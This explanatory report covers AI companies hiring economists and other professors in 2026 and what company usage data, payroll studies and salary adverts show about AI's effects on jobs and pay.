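# Technology companies hiring economists and other professors from universities

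## What was reported in July 2026, and who had moved?

Technology companies have hired professors away from universities for decades, and for most of that time they mainly wanted computer scientists and physicists. AI companies now want economists too. AI may change how many people work and what they earn, the public is nervous about it, and lawmakers are reluctant to act without better data. This hiring goes back to at least 2024, but it drew much more attention in the summer of 2026, when several news reports described well-known professors leaving for companies whose pay and computing power universities cannot match.

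The report that dealt most directly with economists was Tiku (2026), *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, published in the Washington Post in late July. Tiku reported that Google and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, had hired three economics professors since May. Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago went to Google, while Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia went to Anthropic. Tiku also named Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji of Duke University, the chief economist of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The article opened with Jacob Tsimerman, a 38-year-old mathematician and professor at the University of Toronto, who had just won the most prestigious award in mathematics and said at the press conference afterwards that his next job would be in OpenAI's safety division.

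That makes five people, four of them economists. This is a small group to infer a trend from, even if each is prominent.

Technology companies were hiring professors well before 2026. Tsimerman's university lost a more famous professor in 2013, when Geoffrey Hinton sold Google a startup that had grown out of his Toronto lab and joined the company with two of his graduate students. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, treat that move as an early signal of AI research shifting from universities to companies with large computing resources. They also mention Fei-Fei Li, who took leave from Stanford to lead AI work at Google's cloud business. Companies now recruit from a wider range of subjects. Tiku describes them recruiting from departments of philosophy, economics and public policy to answer questions about the consequences of the companies' own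 growth.

### Labs, tenure and leave

An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that builds the most capable AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which is Google's AI division. Despite the name, these labs are businesses with products and investors.

Tenure is a permanent post from which a university can dismiss a professor only for serious cause. Academics spend years earning it, and few other jobs offer similar security. A tenured professor who resigns to join a company gives up that security, but one who takes an unpaid leave of absence gives up the university salary for an agreed period and may then return to the post.

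Tenured professors at Stanford may take two years of unpaid leave in every seven to work in the private sector, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026), and the university allows longer leave for government work. Condoleezza Rice, a former Stanford provost, used that longer allowance to serve as US Secretary of State. A Stanford professor who left for a company in summer 2026 with the full private-sector allowance unused could therefore stay away until summer 2028 before having to choose between the university and the company.

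Some professors keep their university posts when they join a company. Before ChatGPT, many of the top labs let established academics stay at their universities at least part-time, so they could keep teaching and training graduate students while doing research for the company. Professors who spoke to Fortune (2025) disagreed about whether this has become rarer. Some saw no change, while Anasse Bari of New York University thought it had declined because of the competition for talent.

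### The economists, one at a time

Imas's move has the clearest date. Blockchain.News' *Google DeepMind Hires AGI Economics Director* (2026) reports that Imas announced the job, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, in a post on X on 8 May 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a still-theoretical AI that would match human ability across the board. In January, DeepMind had advertised for a "Chief AGI Economist" in London to lead work on how economies might function once such systems exist (Business Today, 2026). The titles differ slightly, and neither outlet connects the advertisement with the hire, but it seems a fair guess that one led to the other. If so, DeepMind had been searching for about four months, which fits an open recruitment process better than a sudden decision to hire from Chicago.

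Jones joined Anthropic on 30 June, while on leave from Stanford. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), a Chinese-language article about the company's recruits, gives that date and places Jones in the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, to work on AI and economic growth. In July Jones also joined an AI task force at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and Anthropic told Tiku that Jones serves there as an independent expert. Jones therefore held all three roles in the same month, and a large part of the worry about independence is how far one person can keep such roles apart.

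Korinek's move is harder to date. Tiku places it after the start of May, and 新智元, writing on 9 August, says only that it happened in the previous six months. By mid-September Korinek was heading Anthropic's research on "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, a profile for the University of Virginia's research news site, lists that job and says Korinek is still a professor of economics at the university and co-director of its Economics of Transformative AI Initiative. Tiku describes Korinek as on leave, which Cole does not mention. Both accounts can be right, since a professor can stop teaching and still run a research programme, but they leave it unclear how much of the Virginia job Korinek has given up.

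Tiku introduces all three as specialists in AI's effect on jobs, which is a bit loose. Jones works on growth. Korinek studies inequality and growth as well as labour markets, and the latest paper Cole describes is about what happens to growth if AI research itself is automated. Imas's new job covers the distribution of wealth as well as labour. As Tiku notes, all three have published on the possible economic benefits of highly advanced AI. They were working on the subject before any of these companies hired them.

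Chatterji, a Duke professor, moved well before the others, becoming OpenAI's first chief economist in October 2024 (*OpenAI has hired Dr. Ronnie Chatterji to be its first chief economist*, The Verge Today, 2024). Chatterji had earlier coordinated the CHIPS programme of support for semiconductor manufacturing at the White House. In September 2026, Chatterji was still on leave from Duke.

At least one person has also left one of these companies. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time, left in May 2026, the same month that Google announced Imas's hiring.

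### What other reporters counted

Two more reports from that summer widen the picture, and neither is mainly about economists.

The Information, a technology news site, looked at computer science. *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a summary in Chinese by 张, gives four of the names the site collected: Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, who both went to Meta; Maissam Barkeshli, who went to Anthropic; and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California, who went to Google DeepMind. Three of the four moved in July. 张 puts Barkeshli at Virginia, which is probably a mistake for Maryland. Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley, said that departures had risen sharply during the year. He is well placed to notice, but this is his judgement rather than a count, and 张 gives no total to compare with earlier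 years.

The Atlantic's rough tally found at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). The tally includes people who joined the companies in any year, so it does not show how many left universities in 2026. The "former" professors could include people who gave up university work long before they joined. The tally also covers every subject. 爱范儿 describes mathematicians, physicists, biologists and computer scientists moving into AI, but does not say how many of the 80 are economists. If all four of the economists Tiku names are among them, those four make up at most one in twenty.

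Lists of this kind need some care because the subject had become a running joke by the summer. On 19 May, the day the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy joined Anthropic, a false report spread on X that Jack Dorsey, the founder of Twitter, had joined too. 新智元 recounts that users copied the format and were soon announcing the appointment of Albert Einstein. Academics also joked about it, and 爱范儿 quotes Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor at Arizona State University, on the new campus catchphrase "I'm joining Anthropic".

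### Later moves

Hiring continued after the Post's report, though most of the newer recruits are not economists. 新智元 lists Jelani Nelson, head of the computer science division at Berkeley, among Anthropic's July recruits. The same article mentions Ben Bernanke, the Nobel-winning economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve. On 9 July Bernanke became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in who sits on the company's board. Bernanke does not belong in the count of hires because a trustee is not a member of the research staff.

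Social Science Space's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in August that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court and a trustee since January, had given up the trustee role to join the company itself. The move also meant leaving a Stanford research centre that Cuéllar had begun to direct only in July. Sarah Soule, an earlier director of the centre and now dean of Stanford's business school, said publicly in September that losing faculty to AI companies was a worry.

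Soule has two absences to cover this year, those of Jones and Andrew Hall, a professor of political economy. Jones's employer is known, but The News International does not name one for Hall. Hall's Stanford University profile page, *Andrew Hall*, lists advisory work for Meta and for the crypto research group of the investment firm a16z, but advising a company is different from taking leave to work there. Hall's absence does not belong on a list of moves to AI labs until someone reports where Hall has gone.

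*Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, an essay by Frazier and Bharat Chandar (Frazier, 2026), mentions unnamed friends and colleagues who have left academic roles, including at the two writers' own universities, Stanford and Texas. The table lists the named moves by date, and it is certainly incomplete. It leans towards people famous enough to attract press coverage and towards a few American universities.

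| Who | From | To | When | Terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronnie Chatterji, economist | Duke | OpenAI, chief economist | October 2024 | On leave | The Verge Today; Tiku |
| Rahul Jain | Southern California | Google DeepMind | March 2026 | On leave | 张 |
| Alexander Imas, economist | Chicago | Google DeepMind, director of AGI economics | Announced 8 May 2026 | On leave | Blockchain.News; Tiku |
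| Anton Korinek, economist | Virginia | Anthropic, head of research on transformative AI | Between May and July 2026 | On leave; still co-directs a Virginia initiative | Tiku; Cole |
| Chad Jones, economist | Stanford | Anthropic Institute | 30 June 2026 | On leave | 新智元; Tiku |
| Sanmi Koyejo | Stanford | Meta Superintelligence Labs | July 2026 | Unclear whether teaching continues | 张 |
| Bo Li | Illinois | Meta | July 2026 | Not stated | 张 |
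| Maissam Barkeshli | Probably Maryland | Anthropic | July 2026 | Not stated | 张 |
| Jelani Nelson | Berkeley | Anthropic | July 2026 | Not stated | 新智元 |
| Jacob Tsimerman, mathematician | Toronto | OpenAI, safety division | Announced July 2026 | On leave | Tiku |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Stanford research centre | Anthropic | By August 2026 | Left the directorship | Social Science Space |

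### "Poached"

All four economists in the table are on leave, so Chicago, Stanford, Virginia and Duke have not so far lost them for good. The Post's headline uses the word "poaching", which suggests a permanent move, but Tiku points out in the article that working for a technology giant often does not require a professor to cut ties with the university.

Gonzalez expects most colleagues who have gone to AI labs on leave to stay in industry when their leave ends. But Gonzalez was talking about computer scientists, who need large amounts of computing power for their research. The prediction may not hold as well for economists, many of whom can do good work with a laptop and a decent dataset. The three economists hired in 2026 had been in their new jobs for less than three months when the Post's report appeared, too short a time to test the prediction on them.

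The reporting has even less detail on pay. Tiku writes that the companies offer better pay than universities and "potentially also stock options in a trillion dollar company", but gives no salary for any economist and doesn't say what Chicago, Stanford, Virginia or Duke had been paying. Any claim that these hires set a record for economists' salaries would need figures from another source.

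## What do economists do inside AI companies, and what can the companies' data show?

Technology companies employed economists long before asking them to study AI's effect on jobs. Hal Varian, then a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, began consulting for Google in 2002 and later became its chief economist. Google was selling advertising space by auction, and economists had long studied auction design. Amazon later hired on a much larger scale, and by 2019 it had more than 150 economists with doctorates, more than any university department has.

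That year Susan Athey and Michael Luca surveyed the field in *Economists (and Economics) in Tech Companies*. Hundreds of economists with PhDs had taken jobs at tech companies over the previous five years. They designed online marketplaces, set prices, ran experiments and advised on strategy. Some forecast demand so that a retailer knew how much to stock. Most of this work was for the employer's own use, and the public rarely saw it.

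### One advertising space, two bidders

As an example of the older job, suppose a search engine has one advertising space to sell beside searches for running shoes. A sports chain bids $4 per click and a small shoe shop bids $3. From past searches, the company expects the chain's advert to get 20 clicks for every 1,000 people who see it, and the shop's to get 40.

The obvious rule gives the space to the highest bidder and charges the runner-up's bid. The chain wins and pays $3 a click, so the search engine earns $60 per 1,000 viewers. If the company instead ranks the adverts by bid times expected clicks, the chain scores 80 and the shop scores 120. The shop wins and pays $2 a click, the lowest price at which its 40 expected clicks still match the chain's score. The search engine then earns $80, a third more from the same two bids.

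Neither bidder can gain by understating what a click is worth, because the bid determines who wins but not what the winner pays. A minimum price of $2.50 a click would raise the revenue to $100. If the company sets the minimum too high, nobody buys, so someone has to estimate what clicks are worth to advertisers. Google's real auctions fill several spaces on a page at once, so it is less clear that bidding honestly is best. Varian published an analysis of that problem in 2007.

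The economists' other main job was running experiments. Steven Tadelis, a Berkeley professor who took leave to work at eBay, helped to run one in which eBay stopped paying for adverts on searches for its own name. Nearly all the visitors still came, through the free search results. The value of economists who do this kind of work shows up in a company's accounts.

### Research meant for outsiders

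The economics professors who moved to AI companies in 2026 went to study how AI affects work and growth, not to set prices or forecast demand, though the companies still need to do both. The companies publish at least some of the professors' results.

OpenAI's *Economist*, an advertisement for a post on its economic research team, gives a fair idea of the daily work. The company wants someone with a PhD and up to five years' experience since, who can use very large datasets to separate what AI has caused from what merely happened at the same time. The economist would write academic papers, technical reports and briefings, and OpenAI also wants the work to provide lessons for its products. It lists the post under finance, which is a bit odd for a research job.

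Anthropic's advertisement for a *Research Economist, Economic Research* describes a similar job. The main duty is to develop the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, but the company also expects recommendations for product decisions and public policy. The work therefore keeps the commercial side of the older job. Both advertisements give salary ranges, but these are for ordinary research posts, and the companies probably hire famous professors another way.

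A third advertisement, Anthropic's *Transformative AI Research Economist, Economic Research*, is closer to Korinek's field. The company wants someone to model growth, jobs and income in an economy that AI has transformed, and to publish forecasts of GDP, productivity and unemployment. Applicants should regard such scenarios as "live questions worth modeling rigorously". An economist who thinks the idea is overblown would presumably not be hired, which matters when reading the team's work.

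Korinek is the first author of a model of this kind. Readers can try it in Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, where they enter their guesses about how capable AI will become and how widely the economy will use it, and the model calculates what the US economy might look like in 2030. The model treats every job as a bundle of tasks. AI leaves some tasks unchanged, helps with some, takes over others and creates new ones. In the milder scenarios, where growth is at most about double its normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range and wages hold steady or rise. In the scenarios where growth is faster than any in economic history, knowledge workers lose pay and job prospects, although society as a whole is far richer. The results depend on the guesses each reader enters, so they are not forecasts in the usual sense.

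The guesses matter so much because economists know little about what AI is doing to the economy now. More than 200 economists, including the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a public statement on this that Korinek helped to organise in July 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) took the title *'We are driving in the fog'* from Korinek's description of the profession's position. The companies do hold one sort of evidence that no university can collect itself.

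### Three companies' records

Usage data are a company's records of what people ask its AI models to do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published research using theirs.

Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, released *How People Use ChatGPT* in September 2025 with several co-authors, including the Harvard economist David Deming. They classified more than a million conversations and found that over 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. Writing was the most common use at work, and most of these requests were to edit or translate text the user already had.

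Anthropic's Index is the longest-running of the three series. As of mid-November 2026, Anthropic had last updated it on 26 June. Google's series started later and is larger. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), the first report, appeared on 23 July. Imas is one of the 18 authors but probably had little to do with collecting the data, which date from April, before Imas announced the move to Google DeepMind.

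### Following one conversation

Anthropic and Google use broadly similar methods, which an invented conversation can help explain. A bookkeeper at a small building firm pastes a list of twelve unpaid invoices into a chatbot and asks it to write a polite reminder to each customer. The bookkeeper reads the drafts, asks for shorter ones, and copies those into an email program.

The company starts by drawing a sample. Google's contained 14,653,926 interactions from 6 to 19 April 2026, including the bookkeeper's. Anthropic used to sample a single week for each report, but it sampled conversations every day for the June edition (Anthropic, 2026). Requests about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, as on an average day in May, so the choice of dates can matter a lot. Google's two weeks include that deadline, and Iscenko and colleagues accept that this may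 have made accountants and similar occupations look more prominent than usual.

Then the company protects the users' privacy. At Google, software first removes contact details, financial records and other identifying information, including the customers and their debts. A classifier decides whether the conversation is about work. A Gemini model writes a short summary, perhaps "drafting reminders for unpaid invoices", and the system discards the full text. The system then groups similar summaries, writes a summary of each group, and drops any group that represents fewer than ten people.

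Next, both companies look for the task in O*NET, a database sponsored by the US government that breaks occupations down into tasks. The classifier infers the occupation from the task, which can differ from the user's actual job. Telling customers about overdue accounts is a typical task for a bill collector, so the classifier may well assign the conversation to that occupation, even though a bookkeeper wrote it. Managers made up 23% of respondents to Anthropic's 2026 survey of Claude users, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes the gap to managers using Claude for things other than managing.

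The next label, which gets the most attention, is whether AI helped with the work or replaced it. The companies call help "augmentation" and replacement "automation". In the January edition of the Index, Anthropic (2026) says it gets its measures by asking Claude set questions about anonymised transcripts. The June edition counts a conversation as automation when the user hands over a task with little or no input. This includes both simple instructions and what Anthropic calls a feedback loop, where the user asks for changes to the result. The bookkeeper did both, so that conversation counts as automation. If the bookkeeper had asked how to word a firm reminder without losing the customer, and then written it themselves, the conversation would probably have counted as augmentation.

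Google might count the same conversation as assistance, even though Anthropic's statistics could count it as replacement. Iscenko and colleagues sort work by what the user intends, with categories such as partial drafting, review, brainstorming and looking things up. They use "automation" only for attempts to get a task done from end to end. The bookkeeper checked the drafts and sent the emails by hand, which sounds more like partial drafting.

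Finally, the company adds up the results. Google counts AI as in use for a task once at least 25 people worldwide have tried the task with Gemini, and the threshold for an occupation is 50 people. Its economists can then compare an occupation's share of work conversations with its share of US employment. The share of conversations is far higher than the share of jobs for software developers and financial analysts, and far lower for cashiers, fast-food workers and home health aides.

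### Broad use, and an argument over "automation"

Google's main finding is that people use AI for work in most occupations, but usually for a small share of the tasks. Iscenko and colleagues found AI in use in 68% of detailed occupations, which together account for about 88% of US employment. But in the typical occupation with any recorded use, people used AI for only 21% of the tasks. They used it for more than three-quarters of the tasks in just 3% of occupations, including software testers and human resources specialists. Intensity of use rose with pay, by more than 2.5% for each 1% increase in an occupation's median earnings.

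Over 86% of conversations in Google's consumer products were not about work. People asked about dealings with government almost twenty times as often as would be expected from the time they spend on them. Iscenko and colleagues estimate that household use could be worth about $100 billion a year in the United States if it saves people 30 minutes a week on average. The estimate depends mostly on that assumption about time saved, which the records don't measure.

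Personal use made up about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, a far smaller share than at Google or OpenAI. Each company's data cover only its own customers, so none of them can stand in for a sample of all workers.

The sharpest disagreement is about automation. Iscenko and colleagues report that people tried to automate a task from end to end in less than 10% of conversations, and see no evidence of imminent mass displacement of white-collar workers. Tiku notes that major news outlets repeated in their headlines the conclusion that AI was helping workers and not replacing them. Anthropic's figures for automation are much higher. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) puts augmentation at 52% of work on Claude's website, down from 57% a year earlier, which leaves nearly half as automation. When businesses connected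 Claude directly to their own software, 77% of the use showed automation patterns, according to Claims Journal (2025).

Part of this gap comes from the definitions, as the bookkeeper's case suggests. Google's figure also covers only non-routine thinking work, such as testing hypotheses or creative design. Such work makes up almost 65% of the work conversations in Google's data, but the figure excludes routine office tasks, which firms have usually found easier to automate.

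A bigger problem is that Google's detailed data leave out paid use of the programming interface that businesses use to build Gemini into their own systems. Anthropic found the most automation in that kind of use. A study that omits those customers will tend to find people working alongside AI, because it mostly covers people typing into a chat window. Iscenko and colleagues say that the data may under-represent professional use by businesses, but the headlines omitted this warning.

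The automation share also depends on which product people use. Anthropic compared blog posts that people wrote in its ordinary chat products with blog posts from Claude Code, a tool that carries out longer jobs with less supervision. The typical chat took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session had one human instruction. As people move to tools like Claude Code, the automation share can rise even if they ask for the same things.

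### What chat records leave out

Suppose the building firm now buys an AI agent that reads its bank account, spots unpaid invoices and sends the reminders. The bookkeeper stops asking a chatbot for help, so those conversations no longer appear in the records. Instead, the records show some automated traffic that is not linked to anyone's job. The usage data look the same whether the bookkeeper has moved on to more interesting work or lost the job.

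Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, had pushed the company to share its usage data. But when policymakers asked about the data at a summit in India in February 2026, Mishkin had to explain that a worker's chats are only partial evidence and don't show whether an AI agent is about to replace an outsourced worker. To learn that, Mishkin told Tiku, someone has to watch a company redesign its workflow to do without the worker.

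Iscenko and colleagues, economists at Google, similarly concede that their data reveal little about whether AI is reducing entry-level hiring. The data also don't show whether users got what they wanted from a conversation, or what people who don't use AI are doing.

Anthropic has tried two ways around the problem, one of which is to ask users. In the spring of 2026 it surveyed Claude users and linked about 9,700 sets of answers to records of how they used it. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but more than a third thought a junior colleague had a greater than 60% chance of losing theirs. Oddly, the people who gave Claude the most work were also the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects. These are opinions from an unusual group, in which about 30% worked in computing or mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12%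 were women.

The other way is to ask employers, which comes closer to what Mishkin had in mind. Anthropic's economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 businesses that use Claude for *Working with AI* (2026), published in November. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, reports that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the position had been eliminated. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. No chat record would contain that decision, because the people it affected never joined the company. Neely also points out the obvious weakness that Anthropic was interviewing its own customers.

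### Payroll data and the 19% gap

Payroll data come from employers, or from the firms that process their payrolls, and record who has a job, what the job is and what it pays. They can show a drop in hiring, which usage data cannot, but they contain no information about AI use at the time.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. All three researchers work at Stanford, and Chandar co-wrote the essay about choosing not to join an AI lab. They track a fixed set of firms, which have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any given month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to AI, mainly using ratings made with GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. Then they compare how employment at each age has changed in each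 group since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

The widely quoted 19% is a relative decline, though it is easy to misread as an absolute one. For every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups in November 2022, there were about 89 by June 2026. In the three less exposed groups, there were about 110. The exposed groups therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had grown at the same rate as the others. The number of young people in exposed jobs fell by about 11%, and the rest of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed groups.

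Older workers show no comparable gap. There is also no sign of mass job loss. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the researchers' own summary of the results, puts the lack of mass job loss first. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, while the rate at which young workers left those jobs fell. This agrees with what Anthropic's customers said in interviews.

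The gap has also grown to 19%, from 15% in the data through July 2025. Earlier versions of the paper had headline figures of 13% and then 16%, but those came from a different calculation, so comparing them with the 19% exaggerates how fast the gap grew.

### How far to trust it

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI is the cause, but they rule out some rival explanations fairly well. The pattern holds when they remove technology firms or computer occupations, and accounting for interest rates barely changes it. They also tried five other measures of exposure, which is reassuring because such measures often conflict. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five such measures and found that they disagreed most about the jobs people worry about, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers.

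Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the shortfall between the most and least exposed fifths drops from about 18% to about 9%. In the sample that starts in 2021, it drops from 19% to 6%, and the 6% could be due to chance. If AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, adjusting for education also removes part of AI's effect. But if the pandemic damaged the training of recent graduates, the smaller shortfall is closer to AI's true effect.

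The pandemic also makes the data harder to interpret. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier rise, returning the gap to its old level in late 2022. The 17-point fall after that still needs explaining. Remote work may account for some of it. The researchers Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work considerably weakened the link with AI, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not find the same in ADP's records.

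The sample is another limitation. ADP's clients in the study are larger than the average firm and have more workers in exposed occupations. About 30% of the records lack a job title, which the researchers fill in where they can from the worker's other records. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the most exposed young workers fell only about 2 percentage points behind the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 points in the ADP data, and the survey's 2-point gap could be zero. This discrepancy is probably the strongest reason to doubt the size of the effect. Government administrative records do show a similar pattern by age and industry, so the direction of the effect looks more reliable than its estimated size.

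### Joining the two

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes several attempts to combine data on what AI is used for with payroll data on who has a job, occupation by occupation. The leading example is again the work of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who matched Anthropic's published figures on how people use Claude for each occupation's tasks to ADP's employment records.

The result is the best clue so far that AI is connected to the gap. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell in occupations where people mostly used Claude to automate tasks. Their employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations that scored one standard deviation (a sizeable difference) higher on automation. The effect faded with age. Where people mostly used Claude as a helper, young workers saw no such decline, and workers over 40 did slightly better. Outsiders could do this work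 because Anthropic releases the data. Anthropic has also offered outside economists grants of $10,000 to $50,000 and advice on using them.

But matching payroll and usage data by occupation is imprecise. A bookkeeper in the payroll data may appear in the usage data as a bill collector, and an average for all bookkeepers mixes firms that use AI to process invoices with firms that have never tried it. If the records were linked by employer, economists could check whether junior hiring fell at the firms that automated the work, whether it fell after they did so, and whether it held steady at similar firms that did not.

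Anthropic has done something like this with its own workforce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior posts made up a shrinking share of technical hiring as AI agents took on more work. By August 2026, the agents that staff directed logged six hours for every hour an employee worked. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (华尔街见闻, 2026), a Chinese-language account, says that the study combined employment records with records of AI use, and that the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. In April, about a third of the company's machine-learning managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Anthropic still tripled in size over the year, and few employers resemble it.

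Doing the same for thousands of ordinary firms would not by itself establish whether AI reduces hiring. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may have been planning to hire fewer people anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn about this, and add that firms may cut hiring in anticipation, before the records show any AI use.

Privacy is the practical obstacle to matching AI conversations with payroll records. Google deliberately breaks the link between a conversation and its user, so nobody could match the data in its July report to a payroll. Anthropic's survey suggests that a company can link records while keeping conversations private, but it relied on people who chose to answer. A payroll match would also need employers' consent, and an employer quietly planning to do without its junior staff has little reason to give it.

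## How much are the economists paid, and is it a record?

None of the reports on the four economists' moves gives a salary. The largest sums in that summer's headlines went to AI researchers, the scientists and engineers who build the models, and to new mathematics graduates, who received million-dollar offers from trading firms.

The figures also measure different things. Base salary is fixed yearly pay before bonuses and shares. Equity is shares, or options to buy them, which employees usually earn over several years. Total compensation is base salary plus bonuses and the yearly value of equity. Almost every public figure for an economist at an AI company is a base salary, while the famous figures for AI researchers usually include equity. Comparing them makes the economists look much worse paid than they may be.

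### What the adverts offer

California requires employers with 15 or more staff to put a pay range in their job adverts. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, so their adverts are the best public evidence of what they pay economists.

In July 2026 OpenAI was offering $266,000 to $385,000 plus equity for an economist with up to five years' experience after the PhD. Anthropic offered $300,000 to $405,000 that spring for someone to model an economy transformed by AI, and by June it was offering the same range for an ordinary research economist.

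The highest figure is in an advert from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit side of OpenAI. Its *Head of Econ Lab* would earn a base salary of $300,000 to $600,000 for running a small team and choosing which research on the economics of advanced AI to fund. Of all the jobs advertised, this is the closest in seniority to one for a well-known professor. But the Foundation wants someone with a background "grounded in the world rather than only in the academy", so it may well hire a former official or banker.

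Anthropic has raised the pay it advertises for economists. In March 2025 it advertised for an economist at $265,000 to $315,000, a midpoint of $290,000. The midpoint for the transformative AI post in spring 2026 was $352,500, about 22% higher, but the two posts had different titles and duties. The 2025 recruit was going to lead the Economic Index, while the 2026 recruit would mainly build models of growth and income. The research economist post allows a closer comparison. Anthropic advertised it at $275,000 to $370,000 in February 2026, and in June the midpoint for the same title was 9% higher.

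The increase hasn't been steady. In March 2026 Anthropic offered at least $320,000 for what appears to be the same research job, more than the minimum it offered in June. OpenAI's *Senior Economist* (2025) had a range of $280,000 to $400,000, above the company's 2026 range for a more junior economist. The ranges probably depend as much on the experience a company wants as on the state of the market.

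Anthropic's *Economist, Policy* (2025) has the clearest explanation of what the figures cover. Base pay is $295,000 to $345,000, and full-time staff also get equity and sometimes a bonus. Pay also varies by location. Anthropic's *Regional Research Economist, Economic Research, London* offers £180,000 to £190,000, less than the San Francisco minimum at any recent exchange rate.

| Advertised | Employer | Post | Base salary | Midpoint |
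|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Economist | $265,000–$315,000 | $290,000 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Senior economist | $280,000–$400,000 | $340,000 |
| October 2025 | Anthropic | Economist, policy | $295,000–$345,000 | $320,000 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Research economist | $275,000–$370,000 | $322,500 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Economist | $320,000–$405,000 | $362,500 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Transformative AI research economist | $300,000–$405,000 | $352,500 |
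| June 2026 | Anthropic | Research economist | $300,000–$405,000 | $352,500 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Economist | $266,000–$385,000 | $325,500 |

### Visa filings

Job adverts give the pay a company expects to offer. Government records also cover some staff, because a US employer must tell the Department of Labor what base salary it will pay before it can hire a foreign specialist on an H-1B visa. Several websites compile these filings.

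H-1B filings show little about what the AI labs pay economists. Ellis' *Anthropic, PBC H1B Salaries* (2026), a tally by an immigration services firm, lists the company's 2025 filings by job title, and none of the titles is "economist". The largest group is "member of technical staff", with 223 posts, a median salary of $315,000 and a maximum of $600,000. Some of these staff may be economists, but the title doesn't distinguish them.

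*Here's How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make* (Shibu, 2026) gives pay ranges from OpenAI's filings for fifteen kinds of job, but economist is not one of them. OpenAI lists its economist vacancy under finance, but pay in the filings for finance staff ranges only from $240,000 to $260,000, so the company seems to pay its economists more than its other finance staff.

The filings are more useful for showing what other employers pay. The website H1B Salary Data lists 114 filings from 2024 with the title "economist". The median salary was $170,000 and the highest was $220,000, which is less than the lowest salary in OpenAI's 2026 range. Many of the filings came from consulting firms and the Federal Reserve. In 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, in the same city as the two AI companies, filed for an economist at $177,400 on a scale that went up to $283,300 (*Economist at Federal Reserve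 Bank of San Francisco $177,400*).

Amazon employs far more economists than either AI lab. America by Numbers' *H1B Visa Economists Salary* lists 85 economist filings for 2026, including 14 from Amazon with an average salary of $173,209. All these filings leave out equity, which is a big part of pay at Amazon, and cover only foreign recruits, many near the start of their careers. Even so, the base pay offered by the AI labs is unusually high for a young economist.

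### What economics professors earn

Full professors of economics at universities that grant PhDs earn roughly 40% more than the average full professor at doctoral universities. They earned an average of $262,782 in 2025–26, according to the American Economic Association's *The Economics Profession*, while associate professors earned $195,262 and assistant professors $164,898. Full professors of all subjects at doctoral universities averaged $184,361, according to The EDU Ledger's *Faculty Pay Fell Behind Inflation as Salary Gaps Persist, AAUP Report Finds*.

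OpenAI's five-year limit makes assistant professors the natural comparison for its post. The bottom of OpenAI's pay range is 61% above assistant professors' average salary, and the midpoint is almost double that average.

Part of that difference arises because American universities commonly pay professors for nine months of the year and leave their summers free, while AI companies pay for twelve months of work. Faculty across all subjects on nine- and ten-month contracts earned an average of $105,657 in 2024–25, according to the National Education Association's *Faculty Pay After the Pandemic* (2026).

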